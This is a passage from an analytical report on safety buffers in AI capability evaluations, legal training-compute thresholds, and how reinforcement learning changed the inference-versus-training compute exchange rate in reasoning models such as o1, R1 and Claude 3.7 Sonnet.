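Individual figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and could mostly give only lower bounds, which they based on cases where a small model with the technique beat a larger one without it. A figure can also be high because more training does little to improve scores on that benchmark. When they re-estimated the gain from chain of thought using newer models, it was smaller.

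They concluded that evaluators should test with the best techniques available and treat the result as a lower bound. They also said that developers could apply safeguards at a capability level below the one that worried them, as Anthropic did, but didn't recommend a size for this buffer. They suspected that combining several techniques would gain less than the product of their separate gains, but had too little data to tell, or to say whether the total had a ceiling.

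A buffer only has to cover techniques that appear after the test, but a single new technique worth 5 times the training compute would take up nearly all of a sixfold buffer, and one worth 30 times would far exceed it. Davidson and colleagues noticed that larger models often gained more from these techniques than smaller ones, so a buffer based on one generation could be too small for the next.

### Anthropic drops the buffer

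The October 2024 revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* links to the work by Davidson and colleagues but has no sixfold buffer. Anthropic explained that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer a model should have. It said it would instead argue that the model was unlikely to reach a dangerous level "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements", meaning techniques that a moderately well-resourced group could use. It would also make informal forecasts of how much the results would improve through further training and better techniques before the next round of tests.

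Anthropic kept the fourfold interval. It now defined a K-fold increase in effective compute as an improvement in a pretrained model's performance on relevant tasks equal to what K times the training compute would bring. It lengthened the other interval from three months to six because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to test thoroughly and improve their methods. Anthropic set this interval in calendar time because it had no good way to measure improvements in fine-tuning and prompting.

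Anthropic did have an informal estimate of the gains from post-training enhancements. To define a dangerous acceleration of AI research, it calculated that effective training compute, in a broad sense, had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, with factors of 4.2 from more compute, 2.8 from better algorithms and 3 from post-training enhancements. At 3 times a year, post-training enhancements multiply effective compute by about 1.3 in three months and 1.7 in six. A fourfold increase in effective compute combined with three months of enhancements comes to about 5.3 times, which the old buffer would have covered with little to spare. With six months of enhancements, the total is 6.9 times, more than the old buffer. The rate of 3 times a year is also an average, and Davidson and colleagues found larger gains from single techniques on particular benchmarks.

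The new version also dropped the 1% rule and the $1,000 budget. Testers now had to use enough resources, including scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting, to match a realistic attacker. Those resources could include inference compute, but Anthropic did not mention it.

In a comment on the LessWrong post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote that the company had significantly under-elicited its models, meaning that its tests had not brought out their full abilities. The commenter added that the models were far enough from the thresholds that better elicitation was still unlikely to take them across. Anthropic has since revised the policy several times, reaching version 3.4 in July 2026.

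### Training-compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers in the same period set thresholds in raw training compute. Like the margins, these thresholds use training compute as a stand-in for capability, but they determine which models a set of rules covers rather than how early a company should act.

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Davidson and colleagues cite common estimates of about 2×10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, so the threshold was about half the training compute of a leading 2023 model. Under *Recital 111*, training compute includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data before deployment. Generating data is a form of inference, but it counts because it goes into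 making the model. Neither Article 51 nor Recital 111 mentions the compute that a finished model uses on its tasks.

The recital describes training compute as one of the relevant approximations for capability but doesn't explain why the threshold should be 10²⁵. The Commission can amend the threshold to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware, and it can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are equivalent. The criteria for designation include a model's autonomy and access to tools.

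In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report to the US government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times the estimated training compute of GPT-4. The threshold was lower, at 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Both thresholds were to apply until the Commerce Department set its own, and the order included no explanation for their size. They did not count compute used to run models after deployment. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

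### What the numbers assume about inference

If a model is a factor of B below a dangerous level, the increase in inference that would close the gap is

$$B^{1/r}.$$

With r = 0.7, a sixfold buffer in effective compute is equivalent to about 13 times the inference used in the test. For Anthropic's autonomy tests, that would mean raising the budget from $1,000 to $13,000 per attempt. After effective compute grows fourfold, the remaining factor of 1.5 is equivalent to only about 1.8 times the inference. In mid-2024, without an automatic checker, extra inference was probably useful up to about 100 times the amount needed for a single answer, which is equivalent to 25 times the training compute. A sixfold buffer was therefore enough only if the tests had already used much of that range, or if nobody would pay for the rest.

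Applied to the legal thresholds, the same formula implies that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could match one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP by using about 27 times as much inference compute, if more inference still improved its results at that scale.

The table gives the assumption behind each number. The companies and lawmakers did not state these assumptions themselves.

| Document | Implied assumption about inference |
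|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Spending more than the test budget adds less than whatever part of the sixfold buffer training growth has left. |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | The best known test methods already use about as much inference as matters, or forecasts will allow for the rest. |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Inference beyond that used in the tests adds nothing by the end of a full testing interval, unless the tests have allowed for it as foreseeable scaffolding. |
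| Anthropic, October 2024 | Testers use as much inference as a realistic attacker would, and any further gain before the next test will be unsurprising. |
| EU AI Act, 10²⁵ FLOP | Models use similar enough amounts of inference for training compute to indicate which are most capable, with individual designation for exceptions. |
| US executive order, 10²⁶ operations | Extra inference does not make a model below the threshold capable enough to need reporting. |

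## What reinforcement learning changed in the first reasoning models, late 2024 to 2025

OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. On the AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%, according to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). OpenAI attributed the improvement to reinforcement learning on the model's chain of thought but published few details. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a comparable model, R1, and described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), so R1 is more useful for understanding how the training works.

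### How the training lengthens reasoning

DeepSeek started from a base model that had only learned to predict text. It gave the model problems with checkable answers, such as maths problems with one numerical answer and programming problems with a set of tests. The first version, R1-Zero, learned from these problems alone, without any human examples of reasoning. Each training step went like this:

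1. The model wrote 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, up to a cap of 32,768 tokens per attempt.
2. A program gave each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 if it wasn't, plus a reward for using the right format.
3. The algorithm compared each attempt's reward with the average for the same problem and divided by the standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

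4. It then adjusted the parameters to make attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely.

Ignoring the format reward, if 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, each correct attempt gets about +1.7 and each incorrect one about −0.6. If all 16 are correct or all are incorrect, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Reinforcement learning can lengthen a model's responses even though the reward does not depend on length. On a problem that the model only sometimes gets right, an attempt that goes back and catches a mistake is more likely to succeed, and it also tends to be longer. Training makes such attempts more common. Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and its first-try accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

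At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the cap to 65,536 tokens, and both response length and accuracy jumped. The old cap had apparently been limiting the model's useful range. (Whether a model can benefit from budgets well beyond those used in its training is a question for the evidence of 2026.)

The finished R1 also learned from some human-readable examples. On problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, it used an average of 8,793 thinking tokens and solved 61.8%, while GPT-4o used 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. R1 adjusts how many tokens it uses, from under 7,000 on simple problems to over 18,000 on the hardest.

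Accuracy and length rise together in other training runs too. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) reports that as a 36-billion-parameter model was trained on competitive programming, its accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of reasoning tokens. Each point on that line comes from a later stage of training than the one before, so the slope combines the effects of better training and longer reasoning and can't be read as b_I.

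Some models were too weak to benefit. When DeepSeek tried the same training on early models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, their responses became longer and repetitive, and accuracy barely improved. A later 7-billion-parameter model, already specialised in mathematics, did gain from it. Training models of this size to imitate a stronger model worked much better. DeepSeek fine-tuned small open models on 800,000 examples, most of which were reasoning examples generated with R1. One with 1.5 billion parameters reached 28.9% on the AIME, about three times GPT-4o's score in the same comparison. Once one developer has trained a model to reason at length, others can use its output to help existing models benefit from longer reasoning, with fairly little compute.

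Reinforcement learning also taught models to do some of the checking that researchers had previously built separate systems to do. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, OpenAI fine-tuned a version of o1, drew 10,000 programs for each part of each problem, and chose among them with a hand-designed system much like AlphaCode's. This system scored 213 points with the 50 submissions per problem that the rules allow. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that o1's successor, o3, later scored 396 on the same problems, above the gold-medal line of about 360. OpenAI drew only about 1,000 programs per problem from o3 and submitted the 50 that had used the most inference compute. In its reasoning, o3 often used a checking strategy that nobody had designed for it, in which it wrote a slow but simple program and compared its output with that of a faster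 one.

### The two curves for o1

With o1, OpenAI published two charts of accuracy on the AIME. One shows accuracy rising with more reinforcement learning, and the other shows it rising with more inference compute per problem. Both are close to straight lines on a logarithmic axis, so they give the two slopes needed for r, but OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes.

Ord estimated the slopes in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025). Both axes appeared to cover a factor of 100, and a version of the chart with relative numbers on the axes, which Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the revised essay, reproduces, confirms this. Across that range, inference compute takes accuracy from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per OOM. Reinforcement learning takes it from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points per OOM. So

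$$r = \frac{30}{16.5} \approx 1.8,$$

which Ord rounds to 2. Using 100 times more inference improves accuracy about as much as using 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chart for o3 supports the lower slope. It covers four OOM of reinforcement learning, over which accuracy on another version of the AIME rises from about 26% to 88%, or 15.5 points per OOM.

The factor of two may arise because attempts get longer as training goes on. If their length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so a hundred times the compute allows only ten times the steps.

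Developers can trade training compute for inference compute only within a limited range. They couldn't skip reinforcement learning and have the base model generate a chain of thought 100 times as long instead, because a base model can't make good use of that much reasoning.

Sampling more answers from o1 helped much less than longer thinking. A vote among 64 answers raised its AIME score from 74% to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to pick from 1,000 answers raised it to 93%. These gains are only about 5 and 6 points per tenfold increase in samples, partly because o1 was already approaching the maximum score.

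### Which training compute counts

The rate of 2 is not directly comparable with the 0.5 to 1 measured before reasoning models, because the earlier rates mostly compared inference with pretraining, while this one compares it with reinforcement learning, a small part of total training compute. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took about 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute for pretraining, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* reports typical figures of 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP for this stage in 2025, when the largest complete training runs took over 10²⁶. These figures are imprecise because some developers count other kinds of fine-tuning as reasoning training.

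If reinforcement learning makes up a share s of all training compute, increasing it by 1% increases the total by only s%. For small changes, therefore,

$$r_{\text{total}} = s \times r_{\text{RL}}.$$

If r_RL is 2, the exchange rate against total training compute is 0.02 when reinforcement learning makes up 1% of that compute, and rises to 1 when it makes up half.

To illustrate the step from o1 to o3, Ord supposes that ten times the reinforcement learning raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute. This 9% increase was worth about three times the inference compute. For pretraining, Ord uses a rough rule, taken from Jones and from Villalobos and Atkinson, that 100 times the training compute is worth 1,000 times the inference compute. The table converts these figures into r. Its last row assumes that the gains from the two stages of training add together.

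| Training compute counted | Increase in training | Inference of equal value | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 10 times | 3 times | 2 |
| Pretraining only | 100 times | 1,000 times | 0.67 |
| All training, from o1 to o3 | 1.09 times | 3 times | 0.07 |
| All training, with reinforcement learning scaled up tenfold after it has matched pretraining | 5.5 times | 3 times | 1.5 |
| All training, with both stages scaled up tenfold | 10 times | 100 times | 0.5 |

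All five rates are consistent with the same capability curve. The third rate is tiny because reinforcement learning used so little compute, not because extra inference was less useful. As reinforcement learning becomes a larger share of total training compute, this rate rises from 0.07 to 1.5 even if models use inference the same way. A chart from xAI suggests that reinforcement learning already made up half of Grok 4's training compute in July 2025.

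A safety buffer in effective compute is measured roughly in units of pretraining, so the second rate is the closest match. At r = 0.67, using up a sixfold buffer takes about 15 times the inference. Mistakenly applying the rate of 2 would give an estimate of only 2.4 times.

Ord also used these figures to estimate that matching the jump between GPT generations through reinforcement learning alone would take a million times as much reinforcement learning compute. Each generation up to GPT-4 had about 100 times the pretraining compute of the last. The estimate depends heavily on the rough rule for pretraining. With the rate of 0.85 that Jones measured in Hex, 100 times the training compute is worth about 225 times the inference compute, and the estimate falls to about 50,000 times. Either increase would be far too expensive now that reinforcement learning is no longer a trivial part of the cost.

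### Denain's objections

Denain, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, agreed with Ord that extra inference is often a more efficient way to improve results than extra reinforcement learning, at least on tasks a model can already do with enough inference. But Denain thought the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure was thin, since it comes from a few points on charts without numbers on their axes. The version of the charts with relative numbers partly resolves this problem. Calculating the ratio of the slopes also doesn't require absolute amounts of compute, only that the two compute axes cover the same factor. The evidence still comes from one company's training method, measured mostly on one exam.

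Denain's other objection was that better algorithms can make reinforcement learning more productive. Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 GPU-hours comparing methods, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. They describe the pass rate R after an amount C of reinforcement learning with an S-curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute that gives half the total gain, and B sets the steepness. At the midpoint, the slope is about 0.58 × B × (A − R₀) per OOM. A method that doubles B also doubles the return on training, so r for reinforcement learning falls from 2 to 1 if the return on inference stays the same.

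Khatri and colleagues found that reinforcement learning methods differ in both steepness and ceiling. Computing the final layer at higher numerical precision alone raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Denain noted that the study's best method had more than twice the slope of the kind of algorithm DeepSeek used for R1, although at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. OpenAI also had little reason to economise while reinforcement learning was a small part of its costs. It is therefore quite likely that r for reinforcement learning has fallen since o1, while reinforcement learning's growing share of training compute has pushed up the rate for all training.

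Nobody can extend these curves very far with confidence. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted both an S-curve and a straight line to new training runs. Both fitted the data almost perfectly and, on mathematics, reliably predicted results up to about twice the compute. Predictions for coding and planning were less reliable. OpenAI's chart for o3 has measurements across the full factor of 10,000, but Ord's million-fold figure is an extrapolation.

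### The gain in units of pretraining

In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Ho and Berg of Epoch AI (2025) converted the whole benefit of reasoning into pretraining compute, so they didn't have to account for reinforcement learning separately. They used the compute-equivalent gain, as Davidson and colleagues had done for earlier techniques. They fitted an S-curve to the benchmark scores and training compute of OpenAI's GPT models to estimate how much pretraining compute would match a reasoning model's score. They then compared that estimate with the training compute of the ordinary model that the reasoning model probably came from.

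GPT-4o would have needed an estimated 9 times its training compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Across two mathematics benchmarks and other pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than the ordinary ones. A tenfold gain exceeds Anthropic's old sixfold buffer, yet the added training compute would hardly have counted toward a threshold set in raw FLOP.

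To separate the effect of training from that of longer thinking, Ho and Berg used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with "extended thinking" on or off. They compared both modes with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they assumed Anthropic had started from. Training and longer thinking each contributed a factor of about 3, or about half of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

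That is enough to estimate r in the same units as most of the older rates. Extended thinking increased the model's output by 10 to 20 times, or 1 to 1.3 OOM, and was worth about 0.5 OOM of pretraining, so r was between 0.4 and 0.5. Even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 2 to 3 times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the full increase was 20 to 60 times. If all of the tenfold gain came from those extra tokens, r would be 0.56 to 0.77. Both estimates are close to what researchers measured before reasoning models existed.

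The estimate of r is very uncertain. With the same even split, r would be 0.8 to 1 if the total gain were 100, and zero if the total gain were 1. Ho and Berg also expected their method to understate the gain. Later GPT models had better algorithms as well as more compute, so the fitted curve overstates how much compute alone improves performance and understates the compute needed to match a reasoning model.

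The gain also depended on the task. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on a mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones on about a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg checked. They showed little sign of improvement on a test of guessing where a photograph was taken or on a creative writing test. Ho and Berg suspected that developers find it harder to train models on tasks without checkable answers, but they weren't sure, because the models did improve on some such tasks.

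### Better reasoning or longer reasoning

Ho and Berg credited training with all of the improvement that appeared with extended thinking off, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet already wrote more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in that mode. To correct for this, Ord drew a line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different output lengths on each benchmark and measured how far Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell below it. That gap is the gain at equal tokens (level). The rest of the improvement comes from longer outputs (range).

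| Benchmark | Gain at equal tokens | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning | Slope per OOM of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% | 19 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% | Under 15 points |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% | About 30 points |

On MATH, the longest outputs were about 30 times as long as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, or 1.48 orders of magnitude (OOM) longer, so the slope is 28 points divided by 1.48 OOM, about 19 points per OOM. For GPQA Diamond, Ord says only that output length increased more than tenfold, so 15 points per OOM is an upper limit.

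The MATH slope also explains much of Ord's disagreement with Ho and Berg. With extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 2 to 3 times as much as its predecessor, which at 19 points per order of magnitude adds 6 to 9 points. Ho and Berg attribute those points to training, while Ord attributes them to inference. The two analyses also use different units, shares of points and shares of compute, which needn't match because an extra point near the top of a benchmark takes more pretraining compute than one in the middle.

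Both analyses assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet started from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic described the newer model, with extended thinking off, as an upgraded version of the older one, which makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it. If Anthropic also improved the base model in other ways, those improvements produced some of the gain at equal tokens. Reinforcement learning would then account for less than Ord's 4 to 9 points, and the total gain from reasoning would be smaller than Ho and Berg estimated. The effect of switching on extended thinking, and so the estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for r, would not change, because that comparison uses a single model.

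Although reinforcement learning directly added only 4 to 9 points, it was important because the model couldn't have used the longer outputs productively without it. It is unclear whether other ways of spending inference compute on older models, such as repeated sampling, would have closed the gap, but DeepSeek found that a vote among 64 answers only raised GPT-4o's AIME score from 9.3% to 13.4%.

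Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears as a single point on each of Ord's charts, so the data can't show whether reinforcement learning made the slope steeper.

### From one reasoning generation to the next

OpenAI has published accuracy at several output lengths for o1, o3 and GPT-5, so we can compare how steeply each model's accuracy rises with output length. Ord found that o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1 for the same score, and that GPT-5 needed about a third as many as o3 on GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench. Each time, the curve moved left by about half an order of magnitude and kept roughly the same slope, so accuracy at a given output length rose, but the gain from multiplying output length stayed about the same. Many of OpenAI's reasoning models also have similar slopes on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

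Ord cited the shift from o1 to o3 as support for the estimate of reinforcement learning's effect, since o3 had about ten times as much of it as o1. The shift from o3 to GPT-5 is weaker support because OpenAI has not disclosed how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 had. New models also have other improvements, which Ord acknowledges would inflate the apparent effect of reinforcement learning.

On FrontierMath, the shift from o4-mini to GPT-5.2 was larger, at about 0.9 orders of magnitude. Denain estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. Some of the drop comes from cheaper hardware and smaller models, and some from training models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.

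If a whole curve moves left by 0.9 OOM, including the point where it flattens, a test with a fixed token budget reaches 0.9 OOM further along it. The useful range beyond the test, K, shrinks by the same amount, and the test becomes more informative. But Denain also points out that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of inference, and that these tasks often need long outputs. So a model can need fewer tokens for old problems and still have a longer useful range on new ones.

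*The Relationship Between Reasoning and Performance in Large Language Models* (Ballon, Algaba and Ginis, 2025) is the most direct early comparison of two generations of reasoning models. It tested OpenAI's o1-mini and its successor o3-mini on 4,428 olympiad-level mathematics problems. At medium reasoning effort (developers can choose low, medium or high), o3-mini was more accurate than o1-mini but used almost the same number of tokens on the problems it solved, which is again a change of level.

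High effort added about 4 points over medium and more than doubled the tokens, so the slope was at most 13 points per tenfold increase in tokens. Ballon and colleagues tested o1-mini at only one setting, so there is no earlier slope to compare it with.

Ballon and colleagues also found that answers with longer reasoning were less likely to be correct, even among problems of similar difficulty. Accuracy fell by 3.16 points for every extra thousand tokens with o1-mini, 1.96 with o3-mini at medium effort and 0.81 with o3-mini at high effort. These figures compare different problems at one setting, whereas a capability curve compares the same problems at different budgets, so they don't show a change in the curve's slope. Models reason for longer when they are stuck, which could explain the drop in accuracy. Ballon and colleagues considered this explanation, along with the possibility that long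 reasoning gives a model more chances to go wrong.

A later experiment favours the first explanation. *Medmarks* (2026) tested the two gpt-oss models on medical questions at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and more reasoning improved results overall. The paper concluded that hard questions cause long reasoning, and that long reasoning doesn't cause the errors.

Some evidence suggests that a model can think for too long. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) grouped R1's attempts at each AIME problem by length. On several problems, accuracy rose with length, peaked and then fell. Differences in difficulty can't explain this, because each comparison is within a single problem. Length may still not be the cause, since an attempt that goes wrong early may also run long. R1 always succeeded at multiplying numbers of up to 6 digits and almost always failed above 12 digits, however long it reasoned.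 The range of lengths over which more reasoning helps can therefore be close to zero for tasks that are too easy or too hard, even when it is wide for those in between.

The table sorts the comparisons between models by what changed. None shows a steeper slope, but only the comparison of o1, o3 and GPT-5 had enough data to test for one.

| Change of model | Level | Slope | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
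| Base model to R1-Zero | Higher, but not measured at equal tokens | Unknown | Longer, from hundreds of tokens to thousands |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4 to 9 points higher at equal tokens | Unknown for the older model | About 30 times longer on MATH |
| o1 to o3, and o3 to GPT-5 | Same score with about a third of the tokens each time | Roughly the same | Unknown |
| o4-mini to GPT-5.2 | Same score with about a ninth of the tokens | Unknown | Unknown |
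| o1-mini to o3-mini | Higher with similar numbers of tokens | Unknown for the older model | Unknown |

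## Whether older models were tested with poor inference methods

The exchange rate depends on the inference method as well as the model. Testers mostly let chat models answer once or vote among a few dozen answers, while reasoning models came with a better method built in. Some of the apparent change in the rate between the two generations may therefore come from the difference in method. If testers had given GPT-4o hundreds of attempts at each problem and a reliable way to pick the best one, they might have seen much of the gain that later came with o1.

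*When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (Emadi, 2026), a review of research on where AI systems should spend their resources, distinguishes capability curves from the frontier. A score depends on the budget, the procedure that uses it, and the information the system has. A capability curve shows the results of only one procedure, while the frontier is the best score that any feasible procedure could reach at each budget. Researchers measured r and K on capability curves, which clearly changed between 2024 and 2025, but the frontier may have changed much less.

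The answer mostly affects when a safety margin based on chat models' measured rate became too small. If chat models could already have achieved the gain, the margin was too small from the day it was written, and better testing would have revealed the problem. If training created the gain, the margin became too small only later, and no test of the older model could have revealed that.

### Many short attempts against one long one

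Suppose a chat model solves a task 2% of the time, and a reasoning model solves it 60% of the time but uses 30 times as many tokens. If the chat model's attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts is correct is

$$1 - 0.98^n.$$

| Model and method | Tokens, in units of one chat answer | Chance of returning a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model, one answer | 1 | 2% |
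| Chat model, 100 answers, one picked at random | 100 | 2% |
| Chat model, 30 answers, perfect checker | 30 | 45% |
| Chat model, 100 answers, perfect checker | 100 | 87% |
| Reasoning model, one answer | 30 | 60% |
| Reasoning model, three answers, perfect checker | 90 | 94% |

With a perfect checker, the chat model needs 46 attempts to pass 60%, which takes about 1.5 times as many tokens as the reasoning model uses. The reasoning model can use the checker too, and it keeps the same advantage at larger budgets, so its curve is the chat model's curve shifted left by about 0.18 orders of magnitude.

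Without a checker, the conclusion reverses. Picking an answer at random leaves the chat model at 2% however many it writes, and voting does even worse if some wrong answer comes up more often than the correct one. Extra samples don't help, so the chat model's K is zero, and training for reasoning has extended the useful range by about 1.5 OOM.

Most real checkers make mistakes. Suppose that a checker accepts correct answers with probability s and wrong answers with probability f, and the system returns the first answer it accepts. Emadi shows that the share of returned answers that are correct is

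$$\frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f},$$

where p is the model's chance of success on each attempt. The number of attempts does not appear in the formula. With s = 0.9 and f = 0.05, the share is 82% for a model that succeeds 20% of the time, but only 27% for the chat model at 2%. To match the reasoning model's 60%, the checker would have to accept no more than about 1.2% of wrong answers, even with unlimited attempts.

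The 2% is the chance of success on a single task. A benchmark average of 2% could instead come from a model that solves 10% of the problems in 20% of attempts and never solves the rest. No amount of sampling would raise that model's score above 10%.

### Base models that overtake their trained versions

The best-known evidence for the objection comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They compared models before and after reinforcement learning, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The models included Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks covered six sets of maths problems, programming, and maths problems with images. The trained versions did better with a few attempts, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On the Minerva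 maths problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more than its trained version with 128 attempts.

Results for Qwen2.5-7B show how this changed during one training run:

| Version | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
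| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, the average gain from sampling fell from 24 to 15 points per order of magnitude. For a tester with a perfect checker, reinforcement learning reduced this gain.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. In one comparison on AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of 30 problems, including all 19 that the trained version solved.

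This may not apply directly to the step from GPT-4o to o1, for two reasons. First, Yue and colleagues were looking for the limits of a model's ability, not its practical use, so they measured coverage, which assumes a perfect checker. Second, reinforcement learning on this small scale often doesn't make answers much longer. In a separate experiment with a similar model, the average answer on MATH500 grew only from 600 to 671 tokens. Yue and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's long reasoning, and it had higher coverage than its base model throughout. Each of its attempts probably used more tokens, but the result suggests that learning to reason at length can add solutions as well as make existing ones more reliable.

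### The conventional-to-reasoning gap

Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, compared nine chat and reasoning models from several companies on eight kinds of task, usually with five runs each. Their "conventional-to-reasoning gap" is the difference between a chat model's best-of-n score, which assumes a perfect checker, and a reasoning model's average score on a single attempt. They measured it from the lowest best-of-5 score to the highest single-attempt average.

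The gap was only 3.5% on GPQA Diamond and 5.5% on SpatialMap, a test of spatial reasoning. It was large on AIME and Omni-MATH, and on two search problems, 3SAT (finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions) and the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of points).

The two narrow gaps are weaker evidence than they look, because both tests are multiple choice. On a question with four options, five random guesses include the right answer 76% of the time. The 3SAT result is more informative, because anyone can check a 3SAT answer by substituting the values, which makes a perfect checker realistic. A large gap remained on that test, although five attempts is not many.

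Balachandran and colleagues also gave GPT-4o up to 256 independent attempts, or up to 32 in sequence with feedback, on AIME 2025 and the travelling salesman problem. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 42% to 95% on easy travelling salesman problems, close to o1's, but barely improved on the hardest ones. On AIME 2025, its accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of calls. Extra attempts with a checker also helped o1, so a fair comparison would give them to both models.

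### Choosing an answer without a checker

The objection would be stronger if older models could choose well among their own answers. In DeepSeek's test, voting among 64 answers raised GPT-4o's AIME score by only about 4 points, but voting is a crude method. Balachandran and colleagues cite an experiment in which Gemini 1.5 Pro outscored o1-preview by sampling answers and verifying them itself.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, used nothing but a base model's own probabilities. Their method, power sampling, raises the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Computing this exactly would mean summing over every possible answer, so the algorithm approximates it:

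1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The algorithm picks a random earlier point, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The algorithm keeps or rejects the new version, favouring text to which the model gives a higher probability.
4. After ten such rewrites, the model moves on to the next block.

On MATH500, this raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.6% to 74.8%, close to the 78.5% that the model reached after reinforcement learning. It used 8.84 times as many tokens, or 0.95 OOM. Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes likely words even more likely, had already raised the score to 69.0% without extra compute, so the additional tokens added only 5.8 points, or about 6 points per OOM. The temperature result is perhaps more important for comparing generations, because a test of the base model at its default temperature would have credited reinforcement learning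 with 29 points, 19 of which could be gained by lowering the temperature.

Methods of this kind keep improving. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed. A model's measured exchange rate can therefore change years after its parameters were fixed.

However, power sampling did little on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried it with Qwen3 base models and a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer. Power sampling added 2 to 4 points on MATH-500 but did not consistently improve scores on the AIME. Reinforcement learning nearly doubled the 4-billion-parameter model's score on 120 AIME problems, from 10.0% to 19.3%.

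To find the source of that gain, Zhang, Lu and colleagues let the base model write the answer but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. This changed only about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain, though it also nearly doubled the length of the answers. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain. A tester could easily have prompted the base model this way, but would have had little reason to try it without having seen the trained model. Most of the gain came from later choices, and the simple rules they tried, such as inserting "Wait", did not reproduce it.

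### Whether longer training adds new solutions

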